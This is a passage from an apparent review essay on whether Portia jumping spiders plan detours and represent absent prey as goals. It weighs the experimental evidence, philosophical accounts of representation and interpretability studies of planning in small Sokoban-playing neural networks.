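3. The spider has had no training on the problem.
4. Something inside the spider must therefore stand in for what it saw.
5. This internal state selects a means to an end.
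6. The spider therefore represents a goal.

The evidence on choice and training is good. Cross and Jackson picked the prey's box at random, and the spiders tended to choose the route to that box. For the 2019 experiment, they also fed the young spiders on prey that, to human eyes, looks little like the Oecobius lures, so a test spider had probably never eaten anything resembling the prey it saw from the tower, or reached such prey by a walkway.

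The prey was missing when the spider acted, but the poles and walkways were still there. With two walkways, the spider only had to retain which of two poles to walk to, which takes one bit of information. Its choice of pole cannot show whether it also remembered prey in a certain box at the end of a certain path, a memory that would contain far more information.

The spider might hold that one bit partly in its posture. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes octopuses that learned to turn left or right at the end of a passage, depending on what they had seen. They moved along the passage with an eye or their body towards the wall on the correct side. When experimenters changed an octopus's posture partway, it did no better than chance. A Portia that climbs down facing the pole it has picked might be doing something similar. An experimenter could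 let the spider climb down onto a small turntable, cover the spider, and rotate the turntable by 90 degrees. If the spider still found the correct pole, posture alone could not explain its choice.

Cross and colleagues discuss two ideas of representation. A remembered pole satisfies only the looser one, in which an animal uses one thing to stand in for another. The stricter one compares a representation to a homomorphism, a mathematical mapping that preserves relations. If the left pole leads to the left box and the left box holds prey, a spider with this kind of representation would have internal states for the pole, the box and the prey, with matching relations between them. It could then work out something new, such as which pole to take after somebody had rearranged the walkways, which it could not do from the memory of one pole alone.

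### The pole as the target

A spider could succeed in the route experiments without ever forming an internal representation of its prey. From the tower, it can see the prey. It looks along the routes, perhaps following edges outwards from the prey, and chooses a pole. It then climbs down, walks to the pole and follows the path to its end. On this account, the pole is the spider's target once it leaves the tower, and it doesn't need to remember the prey.

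This resembles Hill's rule of heading for objects nearer the prey, but it allows for a cleverer spider, because the pole can be in the opposite direction from the prey. Cross and colleagues accept much of it, since they think the spider mainly had to reach the start of the correct path.

The table compares the two accounts.

| Finding | If the spider remembers only a pole | If the spider remembers the prey as a goal |
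|---|---|---|
| Spiders chose the correct pole after the prey had gone | Expected | Expected |
| Spiders walked past the wrong pole to reach the correct one | Expected, if they could tell the poles apart | Expected, if they could tell the poles apart |
| No spider that had seen leaves took the walkway | Expected, if only prey starts the search for a pole | Expected |
| Most spiders on the 2019 walkway did not complete it under the rules | Not expected | Not expected |
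| Many spiders on the wrong route in 1997 turned back at the top of the first pole | Expected only if they noticed that it was the wrong pole | Expected, if they could tell that the route led elsewhere |
| Fewer spiders went on to the prey when its number had changed | Not expected | Expected |

The main findings on route choice fit both accounts equally well. The early retreats are some evidence that the spiders remember the prey, but a spider that had been heading for the other pole might also have retreated because its surroundings looked wrong.

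The spiders' response to the change in number is harder to explain with the pole account. Those spiders had kept a record of their prey for at least the last minute of a detour, so they had not forgotten the prey when they left the tower. But they may not have used that record to find their way. A spider might follow a path to its end and consult its memory of the prey only when it sees prey again.

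Hill's Phidippus clearly remembered their prey after they had an intermediate target, since they later turned to face its position. Cross and colleagues explain that this is useful on a branching plant because the spider can locate the prey again from each new position and choose another short detour. The walkways in the Portia experiments had no branches, so after the first pole the prey's position could no longer help the spider choose a route.

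Cross and colleagues point out that wild Portia often take detours with several branches, which nobody has reproduced in experiments with the genus. A forked walkway would be a good test of the pole account. The experimenter could place the fork where the spider cannot see it from the tower, and remove the prey as usual. A spider that had stored only a pole would have no basis for choosing a branch, while one that remembered the prey's position could take the branch leading towards it.

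### Dennett's creatures and Burge's threshold

In Dennett's scheme, Darwinian creatures rely on inherited solutions, Skinnerian creatures learn by trial and error, and Popperian creatures test their options internally. He named Popperian creatures after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this kind of foresight lets our hypotheses die in our stead. He placed Gregorian creatures, which think with tools such as language, above these three. Cross and colleagues treat the types as regions of a continuum, with blurred boundaries between them.

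Researchers have argued by elimination that Portia is Popperian. The experimenters chose the correct path at random, so the spider could not have inherited the solution, as a Darwinian creature would. It had also never experienced the results of taking either path, so it could not have learned the solution from them, as a Skinnerian creature would.

The argument about training is sound, but the argument about inheritance rules out less than it seems to. If an experimenter places a fly at random, a frog can still turn towards it and snap. The frog could not have inherited the direction of that turn, but it could easily have inherited a procedure for turning towards flies. Few people would conclude that it had tested several turns in its head. Portia might likewise inherit a procedure for finding a connected pole.

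Cross and colleagues accept that Portia inherits its capacity to find solutions, but they say a creature is Popperian because it relies on representations to find them. By this definition, one has to show that Portia uses the right kind of representation before calling it Popperian, so the label is not further evidence that it does.

The best evidence that Portia discards an option before trying it comes from Tarsitano and Andrew's experiment with a broken rampway. The spiders rejected that route without stepping on it, but they did so by looking at the gap and may not have imagined what would happen there. Stronger evidence would be a spider rejecting a route it could no longer see because of something it learned later.

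Cross and Jackson adopt Geffner's phrase "thinking before acting", but not his description of planning as "model-based". They prefer to say that the spider relies on an internal representation of the problem. In planning research, a model usually lets a planner work out the results of actions it has not taken. A representation of the problem might do less, so their claim is easier to support.

They also cite the philosopher Tyler Burge to support the idea that representation marks the threshold of genuine cognition. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge distinguishes merely registering a stimulus from perceiving an object. An important sign of perception is constancy, the ability to see something as having the same size, shape or position even when its image in the eye changes. A prey spider 200 mm away makes an image about half as wide as the same spider at 100 mm. A hunter that recognises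 the spider as the same size at both distances has size constancy.

Portia may well meet Burge's threshold for perceiving objects. It attacks familiar kinds of prey from different angles, and Sivertsen found cells in Phidippus whose responses seemed to adjust for distance. But an animal could perceive objects in Burge's sense and respond only to those in front of it. Meeting the threshold would therefore support the claim that Portia represents the prey it sees, but would do little to show that it represents absent prey as a goal.

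### Cognition outside the brain

Several researchers think that biologists attribute too much of an animal's cognition to its brain. In *Cognition Beyond Representation* (2018), Cheng uses "situated cognition" as a general term for cognition that involves anything beyond a single animal's brain. One form is embodied cognition, in which other parts of the body do some of the processing. An octopus, for example, has far more neurons in its arms than in its central brain, and the arms control many details of their own movement. Another is extended cognition, in which an object outside the body becomes part of the cognitive system.

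Hilton Japyassú and Kevin Laland argue in *Extended spider cognition* that a web can be part of a spider's cognition. A hungry web-building spider tightens its threads, which makes it respond to smaller prey. When experimenters tighten some of the threads, the spider responds faster to prey in that part of the web. The spider's state therefore changes the web, which in turn changes the spider's attention. Philosophers call this two-way test mutual manipulability, and it is meant to exclude things that merely affect an animal, such as the oxygen it breathes.

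The poles in a detour experiment fail this test because moving a pole changes what the spider does, but changing the spider's hunger does not affect the pole. Japyassú and Laland exclude prey for the same reason.

Scanning is a better candidate. Cheng describes desert ants that stop, turn on the spot and look around before choosing a direction. They do this more on the first trip of the day or after an experimenter has changed the scenery, and they often correct their course afterwards. So the ant's uncertainty affects how much it scans, and the scan affects where it goes. Cheng suggests that these movements, though actions, are part of the ant's cognition. Portia's scans are related to its later choices, but an experimenter would still have to show that uncertainty makes it scan more, perhaps by giving some spiders a layout in which the two routes appear to cross.

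Even if scanning is part of how Portia thinks, the scan is over when the spider reaches the ground. The prey is gone, and nothing about the two poles shows which was connected to it. The spider must therefore retain some trace of the earlier view, in its brain or its posture. Once on the walkway, it can follow the path without remembering each bend.

Cross and Jackson reject both Barrett's simple rules and the idea that extended cognition lets Portia do without internal representation. They cite papers by Japyassú and Laland and by Cheng, but neither paper makes such a strong claim about detours. Japyassú and Laland mainly discuss webs, and they cite Portia's route planning as an ability that involves working memory. Cheng also draws his spider examples from web-builders, and he accepts that standard cognition, based on representations in the brain, may have a central role. The two sides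 have little to disagree about here except how much the spider stores.

Van Woerkum (2023), in *Animal navigation without mental representation*, draws a more radical view from the psychologist James Gibson. Gibson thought that animals perceive affordances, or opportunities for action, and that these can be nested. Van Woerkum gives the example of an apple hidden by leaves. The tree can be climbed, climbing it makes it possible to reach the branches, and reaching them makes it possible to gather the apple. With experience, someone standing below can perceive the hidden apple as something to gather. Van Woerkum calls this goal-directed activity "without goal representation".

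The same approach can apply to long journeys. Albatrosses cross the open ocean partly by following changes in smell, which are related to the shape of the seabed. Van Woerkum suggests that they learn sequences of these changes and work out their destination as they go, so they need no map and no calculation before setting off.

*Ecologies of Animal Minds* (Van Woerkum-Rooker, 2024), the doctoral thesis that includes this work, discusses abilities that philosophers call "representation-hungry" because they involve the past, the future or something absent, and so seem to need an internal stand-in. Van Woerkum-Rooker warns that researchers make animals look more human than they are by picking out human-like behaviour and ignoring differences in bodies and surroundings. This worry is reasonable for Portia, because people who see a spider look at a scene for an hour and then walk off may imagine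 what they would be thinking in its place.

The route experiments are difficult for van Woerkum's account, which relies heavily on experience. In this account, an animal finds food nearby, ventures further on later trips, and gradually learns how each part of the journey leads to the next. The test spiders made only one journey. Both poles were equally good for climbing, and the correct one was more attractive only because of prey the spider had seen earlier. The choice is therefore also hard to explain by what a spider learns about climbing in its cage, or by an inherited sensitivity to connected surfaces.

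A follower of Gibson could still say that seeing the prey changed how the spider responded to that pole without creating a representation. If the spider remembers only a pole, this disagreement is mostly about wording. It would be substantive if the spider could use its memory to solve a new problem, for instance after the connections between the poles and the boxes had changed.

### Which explanation should be the default

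Irina Mikhalevich, Russell Powell and Corina Logan argue in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* against settling the matter as many biologists would, by preferring the simpler explanation. They agree that flexible behaviour alone is weak evidence of complex cognition, because several mechanisms can often produce the same behaviour. Their example is the long dispute over whether chimpanzees understand what others want and believe, or only predict behaviour from visible cues. Both sides can explain the same experiments.

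Mikhalevich and her co-authors also define flexibility more narrowly than Cross and colleagues do. They call a behaviour flexible if experience can change the rules that govern it during the animal's life. A spider that chooses a different pole when the prey is in a different box could be following one unchanging rule. By this definition, Portia's use of trial and error in webs is clearer evidence of flexibility than its choice of route on a first attempt.

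The preference for simplicity goes back to the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, who advised against crediting an animal with a higher faculty if a lower one could explain its behaviour. Mikhalevich and her co-authors point out that a simple description can refer to a complicated mechanism. For example, "the spider walks to the pole it has picked" sounds simple, but to pick the pole the spider must tell real connections from apparent ones in a cluttered scene.

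Another defence of simplicity is that complex brains use more energy, so natural selection should favour simpler ones. But according to the paper, brains that use a lot of energy have evolved many times, and an animal might gain a new ability by reusing tissue it already has. Also, two mechanisms that work equally well in one experiment may not in the wild. In the pole account, for example, a spider that forgot its prey at the first stem would do fine on an unbranched walkway but might get lost in a thicket.

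One can express their advice, which is to base the starting hypothesis on what biologists already know about the animal, with a standard rule of probability:

odds after the experiment = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the spider represents a goal, divided by its probability if the spider remembers only a pole. If a correct choice is equally probable under both accounts, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Someone who initially thought a goal representation was 30% likely should still think so, however many spiders choose correctly.

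Suppose, using invented numbers, a better experiment gave a result four times as likely under the goal account as under the alternative. The sceptic's 30% would rise to 63%, and a more sympathetic reader's 60% would rise to 86%. After a second, independent result of the same strength, they would reach 87% and 96%. The starting hypothesis matters much less when the experiments separate the explanations than when they do not.

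The paper proposes using three kinds of evidence together to set the starting odds: flexible behaviour, a varied environment, and brain structures suited to combining information. Its comparisons include chimpanzees with baboons, bumblebees with honeybees, and octopuses with nautiluses. In each comparison, the animal with the more varied environment tended to have better problem-solving ability and a larger version of the relevant brain region. The authors argue that if the same pattern has evolved repeatedly in distant groups, one can expect it in others too.

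Portia's behaviour and environment fit the pattern, but the evidence from its brain is weaker. The paper relies on the mushroom bodies, which in jumping spiders seem to have little to do with the detailed view from the principal eyes. Even a perfect fit would only make some kind of complex cognition more likely. Tracing a route to a pole and remembering that pole is already fairly complex, so the pattern gives little reason to prefer the explanation that the spider remembers its goal.

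### Changing the value of the outcome

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call an action goal-directed only if it depends on the value the animal currently places on the outcome and on whether the action produces that outcome. These two requirements come from experiments with rats and are much stricter than requiring that behaviour look purposeful.

In the standard test of value, a rat first learns to press a lever for a certain food. Later, the experimenter lets it eat the food away from the lever and then makes it feel ill. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything. If the rat presses less than one that still likes the food, it must have combined its knowledge that pressing brings this food with its new dislike of the food. The experimenter must withhold the food in this last stage because the rat could otherwise learn from pressing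 that the result is now unpleasant. Moderately trained rats usually pass, while extensively trained rats often keep pressing out of habit.

To test whether a rat presses in order to get food, the experimenter can give it food whether or not it presses. A rat that was pressing for food should then press less.

A test of value for Portia could use two kinds of prey spider. From the tower, Portia would see one kind at the end of the left walkway and the other at the end of the right, with the sides chosen at random. The experimenter would then hold Portia in a small opaque chamber at the foot of the tower for about a minute, with a dead prey spider coated in something bitter. Half of the Portia tested would bite bitter prey of the first kind, and the other half would bite the second. During that minute, the experimenter would empty the boxes at the ends of both walkways before opening the chamber.

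A spider that remembered only which pole it had picked should walk to that pole whichever prey had tasted bitter, whereas a spider that remembered what was at the end of each path should avoid the path to the bitter kind. If the taste just put spiders off hunting, it should affect both groups equally. If 70% of the spiders headed for a given kind of prey when the other kind was bitter, and 30% did when that kind was bitter itself, about 24 spiders per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Earlier experiments used more spiders, so this number is manageable.

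The spider might learn from a single bite. Japyassú and Laland cite experiments in which spiders learned to avoid dangerous ants, or to search for a particular kind of prey, after one encounter. The experimenter would need to offer each spider both kinds of prey afterwards. If it ate them equally readily, it had not learned to avoid the bitter one, and its choice of walkway would not show whether it represents a goal. The delay also has to be short, because the best evidence for Portia's memory of prey covers only about a minute.

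A second experiment could swap the paths after the spider had left the tower. The experimenter would cover the apparatus and change the connections so that each pole led to the box on the opposite side. The spider would then climb another lookout, from which it could see the walkways but not into the boxes. If it had remembered only which pole to climb, it should still go to that pole. If it remembered which box held the prey, it could trace the new path from that box and choose the other pole.

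No published experiment with Portia does either of these things, although several come fairly close. Portia labiata from Los Baños chose different routes to spitting spiders with and without eggs, and Portia africana took the walkway for prey but not for leaves. In both cases the spider saw the target before choosing, so it did not have to revise the value of something it remembered. In the experiments on memory, the prey changed out of sight, but the spiders held back only once the new prey was in front of them, whereas a rat in the standard test has to change its behaviour before it meets the food again.

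There is somewhat better evidence that Portia takes account of what its actions lead to. In the 2019 experiment, fewer spiders took the walkway when a causeway offered a direct path, and Tarsitano and Andrew's spiders avoided a rampway with a gap. Portia's choices therefore depend on which paths connect to the prey. But each spider in these experiments saw only one layout and could inspect it while choosing. Nobody has tested whether a spider will revise its choice when the connections change and the prey is out of sight.

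### From a remembered target to belief and desire

An animal can remember what to do without remembering a place or an outcome. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees* describes nematode worms that had found food in one arm of a T-shaped maze. In a second run without food, 71% of them turned to the same side, but on a very smooth surface they showed no preference. The review suggests that the worms held an "action plan" in working memory. If a tendency to repeat a turn counts as an action plan, showing that a spider has an action plan does not show that it has a goal.

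An animal that remembers a target can approach it from a new position. Cheng has described much of animal navigation as controlled by servomechanisms, which compare a current reading with a set value and act to reduce the difference. A spider could reach a remembered pole this way, by turning toward it whenever it was off to one side. This would explain how the spider reached the pole, but not why it chose that pole.

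The table shows what more one would need for a goal, and then for a full belief and desire.

| What the spider has | What it could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A remembered target | Head for a place, or turn towards it, when it is out of sight | Strong for Phidippus, and likely for Portia |
| A goal | Choose or abandon a path because of the outcome it remembers there | The route choices fit, but nobody has changed the outcome's value |
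| A belief and a desire | Use the same information for different ends, and pursue the same end with different information | No direct test in Portia |

Suppose a Portia has seen a large spider in the left box. If its memory of this is a belief, the Portia should be able to use it for more than one purpose. A hungry Portia might go left to hunt, while one looking for a safe place to lay its eggs should go right. If the memory could only make the Portia approach the left box, it would combine information and motivation in a single state, and there would be little reason to describe it as a belief plus a desire.

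In a 2007 paper on invertebrate minds, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that navigating insects and spiders have a psychology of beliefs, desires and plans that resembles the human one in basic respects. On his view, the animal must have separate states for how things are and for what it wants, and these must combine to produce its behaviour. He does not require language or conscious reflection.

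Other philosophers set a higher standard. Gareth Evans held that anyone who can think that a thing has a property must also be able to think the same of any other thing they have an idea of. A spider that can represent prey in a box might be unable to represent a mate or itself there, and would then fail this standard. Carruthers replies that the standard is too strict, and that an animal has concepts if it can recombine some of them in some ways. People may not be able to combine all of their ideas either.

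Bees offer better evidence for Carruthers's view than Portia does. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees* reports an experiment in which researchers caught honeybees on the way to a feeding station or back to the hive and released them somewhere else. After getting their bearings, the bees went on to wherever they had been heading. They seem to have used the same knowledge of the landscape whether they were going out for food or returning home. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on Portia, by moving a spider partway through a detour and watching whether it finds a new way to its prey.

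## Planning in small artificial agents

Researchers can look for a plan inside a small artificial neural network, which they cannot yet do in a spider's brain. They can record every unit, alter its activity and run the same problem again. Several groups have done this with networks that solve puzzles. Their results help to test whether a very small brain could plan, whether looking for a long time could make up for its size, and whether researchers can identify a goal from behaviour alone.

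Cross and Jackson, who study Portia, borrow three ways of selecting actions from the artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Hector Geffner and match each to one of Dennett's creatures. The table adds an invented example, a robot that must choose between two walkways to reach its charger.

| Approach | Source of the choice | Dennett's creature | The robot's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired | A rule fixed in advance by a programmer or by natural selection | Darwinian | Always take the walkway nearer the light |
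| Learned | The results of earlier attempts | Skinnerian | Take the walkway that led to the charger last time |
| Model-based | A calculation of where each action leads | Popperian | Check on a map which walkway reaches the charger |

A hard-wired or learned procedure can also be model-based, because the first two terms describe where a procedure came from and the third describes how it works. Portia could inherit a procedure for planning routes, and trial-and-error training could produce a network that plans. Researchers have found good evidence that a network trained this way to play the puzzle game Sokoban plans.

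### Jumping spiders at an AI workshop

AI researchers occasionally cite jumping spiders. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a Santa Fe Institute workshop where the neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen used the spiders as an example of perception as model building. Citing Hill's experiments and the two-route study of 1997, he argued that the spiders do more than follow rules about their immediate surroundings. A model, in his sense, separates the causes of what the eye receives, such as a surface's colour and the light falling on it.

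John Krakauer, a neurologist at the same workshop, wanted to reserve the word "model" for something an animal uses to simulate or predict. He described old experiments in which a decapitated frog wiped an irritant off its skin with one leg, then used the other leg after experimenters amputated the first. Krakauer attributed this response to a control policy, a mapping from states of the body to movements, even though it looks like problem-solving.

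The participants disagreed about which kinds of behaviour require a model. By Krakauer's standard, Portia's detours do not clearly require one, because a spider could trace a route by eye without predicting anything. Behaviour is unlikely to show whether the spider uses a model, but researchers can look for predictions directly in an artificial network.

### A network that learned Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but cannot pull them, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and an open area of at most 8 by 8 squares.

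In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on the game by reinforcement learning, which gradually changes a network so that it earns more reward. Each network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target, and lost a small amount at every step. The training was "model-free", meaning the researchers supplied neither a model of the game nor a search program.

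Their most consistent network has three layers, each laid out like the board, with a group of units for every square. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and it carries its activity over to the next move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A large network that kept no activity between moves solved 96%.

Guez and colleagues took a "behaviourist approach" to planning, looking for good performance on unfamiliar levels, learning from limited data, and improvement with extra computing time. When they trained the network on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller network with one layer and one pass per move. Letting networks of this type run for up to ten extra steps before their first move raised their success on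 harder levels by about 5%.

These results are consistent with planning, but a large collection of learned tricks might also produce them. Guez and colleagues asked whether it would matter if a network imitated a planner almost perfectly without looking ahead. Researchers studying Portia face a similar difficulty in telling planning from behavior that only resembles it.

### Reading the plan and changing it

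In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network of the same design, with three layers, three passes per move and 32 channels per layer (a channel is a grid with one unit for each square of the board). They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

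They first trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 parameters and used activity at that one square, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Both did far better than probes that received the board instead of the network's activity.

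When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network began with a short route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. When they held the agent still for five steps, the predicted paths matched its later moves more closely. The board had not changed, so the improvement must have come from further computation.

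To test whether the network used these paths, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. For each direction a probe has a list of 32 weights, w, and adding w to the 32 activities at a square, g, makes that direction stronger there:

g′ = g + w.

The researchers used this method to mark the short route as one the agent would never take and to mark the first step of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size with random probes.

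| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes varied widely, and some may have worked just by disrupting the short route, but the trained probes did better in every layer. This is much stronger evidence of a plan than any available for Portia, because the researchers changed the plan without changing the puzzle.

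However, the levels were handmade and fairly simple. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried a similar method on difficult standard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect in 49% of cases on average. The figure rose to 83% when they excluded directions that led straight to a dead end and counted a success if any of the remaining alternatives worked. Changing the agent's own direction worked in only 7% of cases, or 21% by the second measure.

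Taufeeque and colleagues could read at least 90% of the network's planned box moves 50 steps before they happened. They did not find the network comparing several complete plans, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search that way.

### How the network builds a path

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by much of the same team, found that planned moves can be read directly from individual channels. For example, high activity at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 carry parts of the plan. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

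The network builds a path in roughly this way:

1. It marks possible moves beside the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. A wall or other obstacle produces negative activity, which spreads back along the path and erases it.
4. If two paths remain for a box, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

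The connections that extend a path encode where each move leads, so the network has learned part of a model of the game. It uses this information to work out moves it has not yet made, so it would probably qualify under Krakauer's strict use of the word. In Geffner's terms, trial-and-error learning has produced something at least partly model-based.

The backward half of the process resembles the way Portia may trace a route outwards from its prey, turning back at gaps. The network extends many paths at once, whereas the spider has to look along them one at a time. The network shows that simple local steps can produce a plan, but not that spiders plan this way.

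The network also shows how an agent could prefer short routes without measuring them. Its training penalised every step, yet Taufeeque and colleagues found that activity along a path does not weaken as the path gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this finding to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

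A similar process might explain why most Portia africana took the causeway in the 2019 study. A spider that goes to whichever path it finishes tracing first would usually choose the short causeway over the long walkway, without comparing their lengths. An experimenter could test this by making the shorter path slower to trace but just as easy to walk on, perhaps by breaking up its outline with a pattern.

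### Agents that search through a learned model

Other compact agents use planning methods that their designers built in. They learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and a separate program uses it to compare possible sequences of actions. One recent example, SpikWM (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026), has 16.81 million parameters and uses units that communicate in brief pulses, somewhat as neurons do.

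SpikWM receives one image of the present scene and another of the desired scene. It converts both into short lists of numbers, then predicts the list that each candidate sequence of 25 commands would produce. The score for a candidate is the squared distance between its predicted result and the goal:

cost = ‖predicted result − goal‖².

The program scores 300 candidate sequences, uses the best to guide the generation of new ones, and repeats this for 30 rounds, so it scores 9,000 sequences per plan. This takes 1.97 seconds on a powerful graphics card and an estimated 1.541 joules. The energy figure is calculated from the number of arithmetic operations, not measured from the card's electricity use.

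The table compares SpikWM with three other planners of similar size. The tasks are pushing a T-shaped block into position, moving between two rooms, setting the joints of a simulated arm, and placing a cube with a gripper. The figures for the other planners come from earlier papers whose test conditions may have differed.

| Planner | Parameters (millions) | Block | Rooms | Arm | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
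| SpikWM | 16.81 | 88.7% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 86.7% |
| LeWM | 18.03 | 90.4% | 86.1% | 78.4% | 64.8% |
| TD-JEPA | 18.03 | 86.0% | 100% | 97.0% | 82.2% |
| Qantara | 21.54 | 90.1% | 100% | 80.9% | 93.7% |

LeWM, which uses ordinary units, planned faster than SpikWM, which took 1.53 seconds per plan, but its estimated energy use was about four times as high. Pulsing units use less energy but can lose information. When Ye and colleagues replaced many of LeWM's units with pulsing ones, the model could no longer distinguish some actions. It made identical predictions for two plans that differed only in their first five commands, even though only one of them reached the goal. Searching longer would not have helped, because the model gave both plans the same score.

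An agent can also save effort by searching fewer possibilities. In *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022), mice crossed an arena while a robot chased them and puffed air at them. The mice avoided the puff in 86% of 230 runs. In simulation, a standard planning program had to examine 175,000 branches per decision to do as well. A program that considered new directions only at certain places, such as where cover met open ground, needed about 100.

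Portia may achieve a similar saving by scanning routes back from the prey. A small robot with a narrow camera could use the same method to cross pipes or branches. The method would help little with pushing a block into position, because the robot can see a path in front of it but not the consequences of a push.

### Whether a brain so small could plan

The Sokoban network is strong evidence that planning does not require a huge number of units. On a 10 by 10 board, including the outer walls, its three layers of 32 channels have 9,600 positions, fewer than the tens of thousands of neurons that researchers estimate a jumping spider has. The number of neurons alone is therefore a poor reason to doubt that Portia plans, though a sceptic could still doubt it for other reasons.

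The copy of the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 has 1.29 million parameters. Most of these are strengths of connections, so they are more like synapses, the connections between neurons, than like neurons. Nobody has counted the synapses in Portia's brain, so we can't conclude that the network is simpler than the brain.

One parameter can correspond to many synapses, because the network uses the same small set of connection strengths at every square. On a board of 100 squares, nine parameters can set the strengths of up to 900 connections, while a brain would presumably need a separate synapse for each.

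Judging by the published layer sizes, about 820,000 of the network's 1.29 million parameters belong to the final stage, which turns the last layer's activity into a move. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with simple readouts, and the remaining network still solved many puzzles, including 64 of 484 that were both taller and wider than its training levels. The part that forms the plan may therefore have only about 470,000 parameters. If a brain needed separate synapses for every square, the same circuit could require tens of millions.

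Portia's brain also has more to do than the Sokoban network. The network receives a grid in which every wall and box is already labelled or has its own colour, whereas Portia has to find stems and gaps in a cluttered scene, and its brain also controls walking, feeding and web-building. A neuron can perform more computation than a typical artificial unit. However, the network of Bush and colleagues was trained on 250 million moves, while the spiders solved their route problem in a single trial, using abilities that came from natural selection and their earlier life in a cage.

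### Whether time can make up for size

Portia might compensate for a small brain by taking longer. The Sokoban networks offer some support for this. In the 2024 study, six extra computing steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%. Without the extra steps, the agent sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box, usually early in a level, and its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable times. When it had to wait six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. Training seems to have favoured the circling because it gave the network more time to compute.

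Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, compared two Sokoban networks that carried their activity from move to move. The four-layer network started with a more complete plan, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves, and both performed almost equally well. Anokhin and colleagues distinguish their approach from that of networks that repeat the same layers on a single input before producing an output.

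Anokhin and colleagues gave both networks about the same amount of computation per move, so the two-layer network did more work in parallel and was not a smaller system overall. Their result shows that time can replace a long chain of processing stages, not that it can replace neurons.

Other results suggest that extra time helps only up to a point. Guez and colleagues found that a single layer repeated nine times did worse than three layers repeated three times. In the 2024 study, the network solved long zigzag puzzles up to 15 squares across but failed on larger ones however long it ran. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues got the network to solve a 40 by 40 level by strengthening the connections that extend a path. The network may have failed on the larger puzzles because the activity along long paths was too weak, which more time would not fix.

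Another weakness of the comparison with Portia is that the network receives the whole board at every step, so extra steps give it no new information. Portia has to inspect the scene piece by piece, and may spend most of its time on the lookout just collecting information. Cross and Jackson did not test whether longer looks led to better choices.

An experimenter could separate the effects of looking and computing by lowering a screen around the tower. Some spiders would see the scene for four minutes and others for eight, and half of each group would then wait behind the screen before climbing down. If the longer view improved their choices, the spiders were probably still gathering useful information. If the wait improved them, the spiders were probably still processing what they had seen. A wait that made no difference would be harder to interpret, because forgetting could cancel out any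 benefit.

### Whether behaviour alone can reveal a goal

The behavioural tests of 2019 suggested that the Sokoban networks plan, and later researchers did find plans inside them. The 2025 study suggests that the network favours whichever path connects first, even though its short routes make it look as if it is minimising the number of steps.

A correct solution to a maze does not show that a system worked out one move after another. *TACIT* (2026) describes a model that turns a picture of an unsolved maze into a picture of its solution through a series of intermediate images. The evidence suggests that the model processes the maze as a whole rather than extending a path step by step.

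A decoder that reads a plan from a system's internal activity may partly create that plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this by making its decoder predict a whole plan at once, because a decoder that predicted one action at a time could use its early guesses to work out the later ones. Researchers recording from a spider's brain will need a similar precaution. If a program can predict the spider's choice from the layout of the poles, also predicting it from brain activity would not be enough to show that the brain contains a plan.

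SpikWM's designers supply its goal as an image, so researchers don't have to infer it. If the designers replace only that image, the program will score the same candidate actions differently. An experimenter cannot insert a new goal into Portia, but the proposed test with bitter prey would do something similar by changing how much the spider wants an outcome it remembers. That test would not require recording from the spider's brain.
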